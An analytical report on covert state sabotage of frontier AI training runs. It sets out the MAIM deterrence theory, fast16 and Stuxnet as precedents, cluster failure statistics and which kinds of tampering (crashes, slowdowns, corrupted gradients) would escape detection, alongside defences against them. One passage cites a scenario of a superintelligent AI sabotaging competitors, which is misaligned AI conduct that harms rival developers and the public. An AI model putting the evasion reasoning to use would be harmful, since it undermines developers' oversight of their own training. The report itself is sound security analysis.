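# Covert sabotage of frontier AI training runs by states that cannot steal the weights

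## What a training run depends on, and how spoiling it differs from stealing it

Covert sabotage of AI training is a state's secret interference with the computations that produce a rival's AI models. The saboteur wants the rival's next model to arrive late or turn out worse than planned, and ideally wants its makers to blame their own engineering. For a state that has fallen behind in AI, stealing the leader's model is in principle more attractive, but sabotage becomes an option to consider when the leader guards the model too well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on the possibility of sabotage. In this theory, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no state dares bid for AI dominance because its rivals would disable the project.

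Hendrycks and colleagues rank hostile acts from least to most escalatory, starting with espionage, then covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks on targets such as cooling systems and power plants, kinetic attacks (physical destruction by weapons such as missiles or drones), and wider hostilities. A state that wants to slow its rival without firing anything has to use covert sabotage or overt cyberattacks. It can break into the rival's computing cluster, disrupt power and cooling, tamper with chips before delivery, or corrupt training data. All four methods affect a model while its developer is still making it. Disabling a finished chatbot that millions of people use is a different kind of attack, and the public would notice it within minutes. Criminals and terrorists could try some of these methods too, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge states the most likely to tamper with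 a frontier model because they have the money, skill and motive.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is a very long list of numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights. During a training run, computers find the weights by repeatedly correcting them over weeks or months.

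Developers train a model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes for lay readers. They first collect and clean data. DeepSeek assembled more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an unusually full public record of a large training effort, generated about 10 trillion tokens of its text artificially.

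Pretraining comes next. Software feeds the data through the model, which predicts each next token, and after every batch the software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI computation, such as GPUs and TPUs. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days. The research group Epoch AI finds that frontier training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and sees economic reasons for developers not to extend runs beyond about nine months.

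Post-training turns the pretrained model into something useful. It combines further training on chosen examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five separate versions this way, each for a different field, such as search or scientific reasoning, and then merged them. The team's post-training lasted about 13 days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, so a developer that guards only pretraining protects less of the model's value than it once did.

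The accelerators have to stay synchronized. The K2 Team's largest model went through 450,000 pretraining steps of about 34 million tokens each. In every step, the accelerators divide up the tokens, each computes its part of the update to the weights, and the network combines the parts before the next step begins. A machine that stops can therefore delay all the others, and one that returns a wrong number can put an error into the weights they all use.

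Engineers follow progress mainly through the loss, a single number for how wrong the model's predictions are. It falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, and a sudden jump means trouble. Engineers therefore keep checkpoints, saved copies of the run's state from which they can restart training. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted several times from a checkpoint just before the jump, and each time the loss jumped again in nearly the same place. Going back about 3,500 steps fixed this, but new spikes appeared a little further on. The team restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times before a slightly earlier one got the run past them. *K2-Horizon* treats all this as ordinary instability. Across pretraining, the team went back past the latest checkpoint 40 times. The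 longest rewind discarded 4,217 steps, under 1% of the run. Of the first phase's spikes, 69% fell on stretches of training that the team later discarded, so they did not affect the finished model.

Training runs produce jumps, stalls and dips even when nobody has tampered with them, and developers do not always find out why. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that restarting from checkpoints did not stop loss spikes from recurring. Two techniques did restore stability, though the developers say they do not fully understand why. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to a mundane cause, training text with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated from beginning to end. Problems can also occur while the loss stays smooth. On one of the K2 Team's smaller models, scores on two standard tests fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next,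 with no spike in the loss.

### Four dependencies

All of this depends on a cluster of thousands of linked accelerators, with their network and storage. Software schedules the job, moves the data, detects failed machines and restarts the run. The K2 Team expects hardware faults at this scale and treats automatic restarts as routine. An intruder who controlled the cluster's software could interfere with both the run and the records engineers would use to work out what had happened.

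A cluster also needs electricity and cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site it tracks at about 1,037 megawatts for the computing hardware alone, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego. For the biggest operators, it assumes that cooling and other overheads add about a fifth at peak. But a site may run many jobs for several users at once, so a blackout would disrupt much other work and might miss the targeted run.

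The third dependency is hardware supply. Few companies can make accelerators of the needed quality, and developers keep buying more of them. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Many people handle equipment on that scale before the developer switches it on.

The fourth thing a training run depends on is data. The American research organisation RAND observes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers often scrape their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and so have less exclusive control over it than over the weights.

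### Theft, degradation and stoppage

Information security classifies harms by whether they breach confidentiality, integrity or availability. Stealing weights breaches confidentiality, the requirement that outsiders cannot access secrets. Covertly degrading a run so that it produces a worse model breaches integrity, the requirement that nobody alters a system without permission. Halting the run breaches availability, the requirement that the system works when its owner needs it.

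RAND's study, a standard reference on protecting frontier models, covers only theft and leaves integrity and availability to others. Banerjee and Aarne take up integrity but consider availability well covered, because a company loses revenue and customers when its service goes down. This reasoning is persuasive for a paid service but less so for training. A halted run also wastes money, but no customers complain, and the commercial pressure is to restart whether or not anyone has established who caused the halt.

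Attacks on integrity aim at either model sabotage or model subversion. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Model subversion makes it serve the attacker, for example through a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on behaviour the developer never intended, such as writing insecure code for one particular customer. A subverter needs the victim to finish a good model and sell it widely, which a saboteur would rather prevent. A state that wants to delay a rival is therefore interested in sabotage, and subversion matters to it mainly because access to the training data could serve either purpose. Banerjee and Aarne exclude one form of sabotage from their scope, the planting of faults and inefficiencies in the training infrastructure, though they find it quite plausible in an intense arms race between the United States and China.

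### What each does to a six-month lead

A thief who steals a model's weights gets the product of someone else's chips, data and research. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

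This example assumes that the leader is six months ahead, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Capability is scored in months of progress, so the leader starts at 30 and the rival at 24, and each gains one point a month. Six months after an operation, their scores are as follows.

| Operation | Leader | Rival | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Theft; the rival builds on the stolen model at full pace | 36 | 36 | 0 |
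| Theft; the rival only uses the stolen model | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Sabotage that costs the leader two months | 34 | 30 | 4 |
| Sabotage that costs the leader six months | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Theft erases the lead immediately, since the rival goes straight from 24 to 30. How long the lead stays erased depends on what the thief can do next. A thief with weak research of its own gets to use a better model for half a year, then ends up where it would have been anyway. Sabotage has to delay the leader by the full six months to close the gap, and even then it gives the saboteur's own companies and armed forces nothing new to use. But theft cannot keep the leader from reaching 36. A state that fears the leader's next model more than it wants the present one therefore has a reason to prefer sabotage, even though it looks like the worse trade.

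The table probably overstates the benefit of sabotage slightly, because it assumes that the rival advances independently of the leader. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes how followers can learn what works from publications, rumours and the outputs of leading models, and skip expensive experiments. If half the rival's progress came that way, a two-month delay to the leader would also delay the rival by one month, and the lead would shrink only from six months to five. Denain and Wu acknowledge that the evidence for such catching up is thin. They have figures for three companies, and only one of the two followers fits the pattern.

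### Three tests for an operation

Detectability is how likely the developer is to learn that a fault was deliberate, and how soon. Deniability is how well the responsible state can avoid credible blame. A developer might learn within an hour that someone had cut its power on purpose, but never establish who did it (attribution). States care about the difference because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, getting caught causes diplomatic damage and risks retaliation. Effectiveness, the last test, is the delay to the rival's capabilities compared with the size of its lead. A two-month delay matters much more when the rival is three months ahead than when it is twelve months ahead.

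It is hard to do serious damage to a training run without being noticed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that training runs are unpredictable enough, even without bugs, to hide many cyberattacks. The K2 Team's record supports this, but it also suggests that such cover may be of little use to a saboteur. Engineers respond to a fault that looks like an ordinary spike as they would to any other spike, and the K2 Team's worst single response used up less than 1% of the run. To delay the leader by months, a saboteur must either do enough damage to stop the work, which brings investigators, or keep the damage unnoticed until the run has used up most of its time.

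Even a wholly ruined run is a limited loss. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The developer would still have the results of the experiments that the rest of that spending paid for, and it could try again, perhaps faster. Lee calculated in December 2025 that one large site could already complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month.

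That leaves slow, unnoticed degradation as the saboteur's best hope, but Banerjee and Aarne think benchmarks and performance monitoring would catch degraded capability relatively easily. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that AI-driven surveillance will make covert sabotage even harder. In a separate blog post, Banerjee is less confident. Some damage might show up only in real use and not on benchmarks, a visible drop in performance might not reveal its source, and developers in a hurry may skip checks even when they have all the data to perform them. If the harm is too faint for the developer's own tests to find, a foreign intelligence service will also struggle to measure it, and may never learn whether the sabotage delayed the developer by a month or not at all.

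## What covert sabotage of technical programmes has achieved before

States have tried to degrade technical programmes slowly and without being noticed, mostly nuclear and missile programmes. The closest precedent for tampering with a training run is fast16, malware from about 2005 that altered the results of simulations used in nuclear weapon design. Nobody described it publicly until April 2026. Stuxnet, which broke uranium centrifuges in Iran, is far better known. Since it came to light in 2010, analysts have argued about how much it achieved.

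### Fast16

A country that wants a nuclear weapon but can't risk testing one has to rely on simulation. In an implosion design, high explosives squeeze a uranium core until a chain reaction begins, and engineers use software to estimate whether a design will squeeze it enough. Two commercial programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, can model this, though they are also used to simulate things like car crashes. Iranian researchers were using both at the time, according to the physicist David Albright, whom the journalist Kim Zetter interviewed for *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* in Zetter Zero Day.

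SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published the first public analysis, *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026). It describes malware with two main parts, a carrier program that copied itself from machine to machine and a driver that altered certain programs in memory as the computer loaded them. The driver had 101 rules for recognising the code it was meant to change. When SentinelLABS ran those rules against a large collection of software from the period, fewer than ten files matched two or more, and all of them were tools for precise engineering or physics calculations. Most of the inserted code was of a kind common in malware, but one block only did arithmetic on the host program's numbers. SentinelLABS named LS-DYNA as a likely target, along with a Chinese program for structural engineering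 and a Portuguese one for modelling water, but could not tell which calculations the malware was meant to spoil.

Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May by the team that had earlier deciphered Stuxnet, identifies the target as nuclear weapons calculations in the simulation programs LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. The malware interfered only with full-scale simulations of high-explosive detonations, and only once the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. According to Symantec, uranium reaches that density only under the shock compression of an implosion device. Other simulations on an infected computer, such as car crashes, would have given correct results. Above the threshold, the malware gradually lowered the pressure values, in some versions to a tenth of their true value or less.

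An engineer who doubts a result will usually repeat the calculation on another machine. SentinelLABS points out that this check would have foiled the sabotage if the second machine had been clean. The carrier made a clean second machine less likely by installing the same driver on other computers in the network, so that they would all produce the same wrong answer. It did not install itself where it found any of 18 security products, and Symantec found that the carrier's makers had built it not to spread beyond the target's network.

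Analysts disagree about the purpose of the sabotage. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis written before Symantec confirmed the target, guesses that the malware made some material look stronger than it was, so that the real object would fail early. Albright thinks it made sound designs look like failures. Engineers would have seen a core that fell just short of the pressure needed for a chain reaction, and would have wasted months correcting a sound design. Albright also doubts that false figures were ever used in real hardware. Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or merely odd numbers.

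The engineers may well have noticed that something was wrong. The malware changed single output values and left related ones alone, which could produce inconsistencies that an expert would spot. Its rules also fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the simulation software, and the malware's developers seem to have added support for one older build after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users went back to an earlier version after seeing strange results, and that the saboteurs then targeted that version too. This is an inference from the order of the code, and Symantec calls the evidence anecdotal. If it is right, the engineers detected a fault and blamed the software vendor, and the saboteurs must have had regular intelligence about what was running on their victims' computers.

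The evidence about who made fast16 is indirect. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Among them was a list of driver names that NSA operators used to tell which software on a target's computer was friendly and which was a reason to withdraw. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelLABS connected the carrier program to this list because a file path inside the program contains the same name. Zetter concludes that the United States, Israel or another ally probably made fast16. Albright points to Iran as the target because of the timing, the focus on uranium and the access required, but does not exclude North Korea or Syria.

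The Chinese security company Antiy accepts that the fast16 research is technically strong. But Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* treats the publication of that research as part of an American pressure campaign in the Middle East, and disputes the claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet. Antiy has a good case on the dates. Stuxnet became public in 2010, but it was already being prepared in 2005 and was in place at its target by 2007. Zetter also treats fast16 and Stuxnet as roughly contemporary.

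The first public account of Fast16 appeared more than twenty years after its makers compiled the carrier on 30 August 2005, and nine years after its name leaked. Someone uploaded a copy in October 2017 to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many antivirus products, but Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne didn't notice it until two years later. Years of attempts to decipher it failed, until he and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, turned to AI for help. When SentinelLABS published its findings, only one of VirusTotal's scanners flagged the file. It is unknown whether the victims ever found it.

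It is also unknown whether fast16 slowed anything down. Symantec judges that it "would likely have delayed and disrupted" work on a weapon, and Albright thinks it could have been very disruptive, but both infer this from the malware's design, and neither has an Iranian account of simulations that went wrong. Iranian documents that Israel obtained in 2018 describe design problems and gaps in scientific knowledge, but these date from before 2003, so fast16 did not cause them. The weapons programme may hardly have existed by 2005. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed that it had resumed. Albright thinks that a much smaller effort continued, mainly on computers. The modelling did not end for good. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), which Albright founded, lists many recent Iranian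 studies that it considers likely violations of a ban on simulating nuclear explosive devices.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet damaged physical machines that international inspectors could count. These were centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant, where thousands of them spun uranium gas at high speed. The malware varied the speed until the metal gave way, and it showed the operators old readings so that everything looked normal. In *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, Aanonsen (2025) attributes the operation mainly to the United States and Israel and says the plant's managers were convinced that human error had caused the damage.

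The attackers seem to have limited the damage on purpose. A version of Stuxnet active by late 2007 closed valves in only six of the 18 cascades (groups of 164 linked centrifuges) in one section of the plant. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this could have damaged many machines without breaking so many that the operators became suspicious.

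The standard figure for the later damage comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which drew on inspection reports. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had at most 8,692 installed, a loss of more than 11%. But the centrifuges were poorly designed, and officials close to the inspectors said that up to 10% could fail in a normal year, or up to about 870 in a plant of that size. If Stuxnet was the cause, it destroyed roughly as many centrifuges in a few months as might ordinarily fail in a year. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not rule out a bad batch of parts.

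Stuxnet went undiscovered for almost three years, from its installation in autumn 2007 to June 2010. It was found because it spread to computers outside Natanz, some of which crashed. Fast16 stayed inside its target's network and remained unknown for two decades. In these two cases, the difference in time to discovery depended more on how far the malware spread than on anything the victims did, though two cases cannot establish a rule.

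Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused to Iran's nuclear programme range from none to about two years. US officials put it at 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet: The World's First Cyber... Boomerang?* (*Inquiries Journal*). A draft report by Albright's institute, quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), found that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and slowed the Natanz plant's expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Barzashka (2013) is the most sceptical, calling the evidence of any impact circumstantial and arguing in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the attack may even have benefited Iran overall.

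The official estimate of an 18-month delay is hard to explain by the broken centrifuges alone. If every installed machine had been enriching uranium and Iran took six months to replace the 1,000 it lost, the plant would have lost 11.5% of its output for 26 weeks, or about three weeks of production. An 18-month delay would have to come mostly from other effects, such as slower expansion, shutdowns and time spent investigating the wrong cause.

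There are some signs that Stuxnet disrupted the plant. In August 2010 six cascades in the worst-hit section were still idle, and the plant was using more uranium gas for each kilogram of product than before. In November Iran briefly stopped enrichment altogether. Yet output rose while the centrifuges were failing. Figures in BASIC's *Latest IAEA assessment of Iran’s nuclear program echoes recent Agency reports* imply that Iran produced about 4.3 kilograms a day between October 2010 and February 2011, up from an average of about 2.3 over the previous three and a half years, which included the plant's start-up. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay's judgement that Stuxnet caused a temporary slow-down at best.

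The stockpile might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so its growth does not rule out a delay. Albright and colleagues observe that the centrifuges produced far less than they were designed to. Still, the published numbers for enriched uranium fit a delay of weeks or a few months much better than one of two years. The people who made the boldest claims on either side also had reasons to make them. American officials wanted credit for the operation, and Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

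The covert operation ended when it was discovered, but some of its effects lasted. Zetter reports that Iranian engineers lost confidence in their equipment and came to suspect sabotage whenever something broke. Such distrust slows work, since engineers have to investigate faults they would once have simply repaired. It also makes the next operation harder, because the victims are now looking for sabotage.

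The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, as summarised by Aanonsen, argues that an attacker who wants more speed, intensity or control in a cyber operation has to give up some of the other two, so most operations are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to matter much. Stuxnet fits this fairly well, since its makers kept the damage low to stay hidden and still lost control of the code. Jason Healey, another scholar of cyber conflict, replies that states have so far been unwilling to take bigger risks, and that the effects of repeated operations against many systems could add up. This objection has some force for AI, because a government that expected a rival to gain lasting dominance would have unusually strong reasons to take risks.

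### Flawed bomb plans and failed missiles

Sabotage can also help its target, as Operation Merlin may have done. In 2000 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a Russian nuclear engineer deliver plans for part of a nuclear weapon to an Iranian office in Vienna. The plans contained deliberate errors meant to lead Iranian scientists into years of useless work. James Risen, the journalist who revealed the operation in *State of War* (2006), wrote that the Russian spotted a flaw almost at once and hinted at it in a letter delivered with the plans. According to Risen, competent Iranian scientists could have found the errors and learned from the rest of the plans. Prosecution witnesses disputed this at the 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer convicted of leaking the story, and described a careful operation with well-hidden flaws.

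No public evidence shows that Iran built anything from the plans, so both the harm and the benefit remain hypothetical. But the method is inherently risky, because the plans had to be mostly right to pass as genuine, and a recipient who found the errors would have been left with the correct parts. Any sabotaged gift that the victim has to accept willingly carries the same risk, including a useful dataset or piece of software with a hidden fault.

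North Korea's missile tests show how easily observers can mistake ordinary failure for sabotage, or the reverse. In March 2017 David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* that three years earlier President Barack Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, hoping to make launches fail in their first seconds. Many launches then failed, including seven of the eight tests of the intermediate-range Musudan missile in 2016. Sanger and Broad acknowledged that bad manufacturing or inexperience could also explain the failures. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in North Korean weapons, argued that they probably did, because the failures were concentrated in new designs while older missiles kept flying well.

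Nobody outside the governments concerned can establish whether the United States disabled the Musudan missile, but North Korea's later tests suggest that any sabotage had a limited effect. North Korea stopped testing the Musudan, switched to missiles with a different engine, and flew one successfully in May 2017. By the end of that year it had tested missiles of intercontinental range. If the United States did disable the Musudan, it may have pushed North Korea towards a better design.

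### What carries over to AI training

Writing about the discovery of fast16 in *Import AI 457*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark imagines a superintelligent system using something similar to prevent anyone from building a competitor. A government could have the same motive, and a training run resembles the simulations that fast16 corrupted. Both are expensive calculations whose right answer nobody knows beforehand, whether that is the pressure in a new warhead or the performance of a model larger than any before it. Failures without sabotage are also common in both fields. The K2 Team had to restart its run many times, and Natanz lost centrifuges every year to ordinary faults.

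A model is far easier to test than a bomb. Developers can run benchmarks on every checkpoint, whereas Iran had no comparable test short of setting off a nuclear explosion. But Banerjee cautions that benchmarks may not reveal the source of a problem. In Symantec's reconstruction of the fast16 case, for example, the victims apparently saw that their results were wrong and spent their time changing software versions.

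The remedy that SentinelLABS identifies, repeating the calculation on a separate system, also applies to training. An AI developer can rerun part of a training run on other machines and compare the results. This check can miss sabotage if the machines share a network and an administrator with the original ones, because both sets may have the same infection.

Fast16's makers also had an easier target than an AI developer would be. LS-DYNA and AUTODYN were commercially available, and they modelled physics that weapons laboratories already understood. Even so, the saboteurs had to support up to ten builds, and Vikram Thakur of Symantec describes the expertise and human effort involved as massive. A frontier developer's training software is largely private and changes constantly. A saboteur would need continuing access to the developer's systems or staff to keep up with it, and a state with that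 access might well be able to steal the weights instead.

The greatest difference is how quickly the victim can recover. Iran's enrichment programme was under sanctions, bought some of its equipment through smugglers and could not openly ask the manufacturers for help. Albright and colleagues judged that Western interference with this supply had slowed the programme significantly, but Iran replaced the 1,000 centrifuges within months. An American AI company buys its equipment openly, employs many engineers and can call in outside investigators, so it should recover faster from the same amount of damage. Sabotaging one company would also leave its competitors unharmed, so a state that wanted to slow the United States as a whole would have to sabotage several at once.

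These cases are a weaker guide to how long sabotage of an AI training run would stay hidden. Stuxnet went undiscovered for three years, about four times the length of the longest training run that Epoch AI considers economic. A saboteur who stayed in a developer's systems that long could interfere with several generations of models. But Stuxnet and fast16 date from a time when, as Thakur notes, most people still trusted their computers. Engineers today are quicker to suspect an intruder.

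Frontier developers can also use AI to look for sabotage. After publishing its findings on fast16, SentinelOne turned the investigation into an eight-stage test for AI models. According to SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), two of the six model families tested completed the whole investigation, though both made real errors. A frontier developer has better access to such models than almost any other victim would. They shorten the analysis of a suspicious file, but someone or something must first pick out the file, and the fast16 sample was in a public collection for two years before anyone did.

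The operations against Iran also had a more modest aim than catching up with a rival. Zetter describes fast16 and Stuxnet as attempts to gain time until Iran returned to negotiations, and a delay of a few months could be enough for that. A state that sabotaged a rival's AI training without expecting negotiations would have to use the delay to catch up by its own efforts.

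## Intrusion into the cluster that runs the training

An intruder inside a training cluster can try to stop the run or leave it running and spoil the result. Stopping it is technically easier, but large runs already stop several times a day for ordinary reasons, and developers have become good at restarting them.

### How often runs stop on their own

The best-known figures on interruptions to training come from Llama 3, a model that Meta described in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, recounts that Meta used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. Automated recovery still kept the run productive more than 90% of the time.

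Newer runs fail at similar rates. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a model with 501 billion weights on 6,144 GPUs. Pretraining lasted 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other things, and the job recovered 103 times. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs.

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow, because any one of thousands of parts can stop the whole job. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) calculates a cluster's average time between failures as the average for one chip divided by the number of chips. Multiplying a cluster's average by its number of chips therefore gives a per-chip figure that can be compared across runs of different sizes.

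| Run | Accelerators | Average time between failures | Accelerator-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 78 hours | 39,000 |
| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 29,000 |

The three sources count failures slightly differently, so the differences in the last column may mean little. At these rates, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have a failure every 17 to 30 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a separate estimate of about 30 minutes for a cluster of that size.

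Engineers also stop runs on purpose to change the code or the data. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports incidents over three months across 778,135 training jobs at the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Deliberate restarts of this kind made up 17% of the incidents.

### What a crash costs

Checkpoints limit the damage from a crash, but saving them takes time as well. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting how long a run will last, divides the total into productive training, the first start-up, recovery from faults and the saving of checkpoints. A developer that saves too often wastes time on saving, and one that saves too seldom loses more work in each crash. John Young published the standard approximation for the best interval in 1974:

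T = √(2 × S × F)

T is the time between checkpoints, S is how long training pauses for each save, F is the average time between failures, and R is how long a restart takes. The cluster wastes roughly S/T + (T/2 + R)/F of its time. The first term is the share spent saving. The second is the share lost to failures, since a crash destroys half an interval's work on average and the job then has to restart. The rest is the goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on training progress that the developer keeps.

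Suppose each save pauses training for one minute and each restart takes ten minutes, close to Reflection AI's median of 9.7. A run that needs 60 days of productive training then looks like this.

| Average time between failures | Best checkpoint interval | Lost to saving | Lost to failures | Goodput | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 minutes | 40 minutes | 2.5% | 3.75% | 94% | 64 days |
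| 200 minutes | 20 minutes | 5% | 10% | 85% | 71 days |
| 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100 days |

The failure rate in the middle row is close to Llama 3's. The approximation underestimates goodput in the last row, where a fuller calculation gives about 66% and a run of 90 days.

An intruder who made a cluster fail four times as often throughout the run would delay the model by nearly three weeks. That would take about 2,600 crashes, compared with about 500 in an ordinary run of this kind. Engineers would have to restart the job nearly thirty times a day instead of seven, and they would investigate the cause.

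In practice, each crash loses more time than the formula implies. Reflection AI found that its hardware took a median of 50 minutes after a restart to return to 95% of normal speed, and estimates that a typical restart loses roughly an hour in total. At that rate, 24 extra crashes would set a developer back a day, and about 720 would set it back a month.

Developers can also reduce the time lost to faults. Reflection AI's goodput rose from 73.2% for most of the run to 92.3% in the last fifth, after engineers adjusted their alerts, changed how often they saved checkpoints and improved the detection of bad hardware. At ByteDance, one run on 9,600 GPUs was productive 97% of the time over three months. Wan and colleagues report that their system can save a checkpoint after every training step while adding less than 0.9% to the running time, which nearly eliminates lost work. *Decoupled DiLoCo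 for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a system that divides the cluster into groups that can train separately for a while, so that a fault in one group need not halt the others. These measures were designed for accidents, but they work equally well against an intruder who can only cause crashes.

An intruder with wide enough access could do more damage by destroying the checkpoints along with the job. The developer would then lose all progress since the last copy that the intruder could not reach. This would be hard to pass off as an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues rank making GPUs fail more often as covert sabotage, but deleting a rival's code as an overt attack. Keeping a recent copy disconnected from the cluster is also a cheap safeguard, since a full pretraining checkpoint of Beam took up 7.7 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

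Slowing a run is less conspicuous than stopping it, because network congestion and worn hardware slow runs all the time. According to *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for communication between accelerators, slowdowns from congestion last 72 minutes on average, and those from faulty hardware can last much longer. They are hard to trace because when one part of a cluster slows down, the others wait for it and all the measurements drop together. Developers also slow their own runs by accident. Reflection AI found that one routine in its software was taking computing capacity that the network needed, and replacing it cut the time per training step by 10%. If a saboteur caused a slowdown of that size and nobody found it, a 90-day run would take about ten days longer.

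### What engineers do when a run fails

Whether a developer would recognise a deliberate crash depends on how closely its engineers examine crashes. Wan and colleagues found that most failures at ByteDance produced a clear error message. The system detected these within about a minute, and finding the faulty machine took another 2 to 15 minutes. In more than a tenth of incidents, the job hung, slowed down or began producing nonsense without a clear error message. Engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang. They needed more than eight hours of testing to find a GPU that was returning wrong results without raising an error (silent data corruption).

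The cause is rarely clear from the symptoms alone. Among the largest jobs, Wan and colleagues traced 62 crashes with the same memory error, 21 to faulty infrastructure and 41 to mistakes in ByteDance's own code. Their categories did not include sabotage. ByteDance's system resumes the run without an exact diagnosis, by removing a whole group of suspect machines and, if necessary, returning to an earlier version of the code.

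Engineers would therefore probably treat a few deliberate crashes as routine and lose little time to them.

### Whether training noise hides a worse model

Damaging the model without stopping the run looks more promising for a saboteur who wants a delay of months. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine hackers subtly degrading the training process so that the finished model is merely lacklustre. They expect this to go unnoticed because even identical runs can turn out differently. Banerjee and Aarne think tampering with a model's weights is relatively easy to detect. Weights set to zero remain visible, and adding random noise makes the loss jump well above the values the developer logged with earlier checkpoints.

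These claims partly concern different operations. Banerjee and Aarne consider an intruder who changes the weights in a saved model, which the developer can compare with a clean earlier version. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider an intruder who corrupts the gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights at each step. When the training process itself is faulty, every checkpoint accurately records its faulty results, so no clean version exists.

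Training is also more repeatable than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. After some manual restarts, ByteDance's engineers go back several steps and check that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit. When Reflection AI moves work between clusters, it compares the losses step by step and tests whether the differences average to zero. Such checks can expose tampering that affects only certain machines or begins partway through a run, but not a mistake in the code, because the same faulty code gives the same result every time.

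An accidental bug shows how long such a mistake can go unnoticed. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes what went wrong when the AI company Hugging Face trained a model with 3 billion weights that year. The software split the model across several GPUs, each of which should have started from a different random seed, a number that determines its random choices. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that a bug gave them all the same seed. The model still learned, but less well than it should have. Engineers noticed after 1 trillion tokens that it was underperforming, and they had to restart the run from the beginning. For comparison, Reflection AI trained Beam on slightly more than 1 trillion tokens a day. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a commentary on the playbook, Hugging Face's engineers caught the bug only because they were carefully comparing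 the model's progress against a reference.

Other silent bugs, which can make a model less accurate without producing any error message, have been in software that many developers share. *TTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds such bugs by comparing distributed training with a trusted reference. The tool would have caught all 11 past bugs gathered from two widely used libraries. It also found three new bugs in the latest stable releases, and the chipmaker NVIDIA confirmed them.

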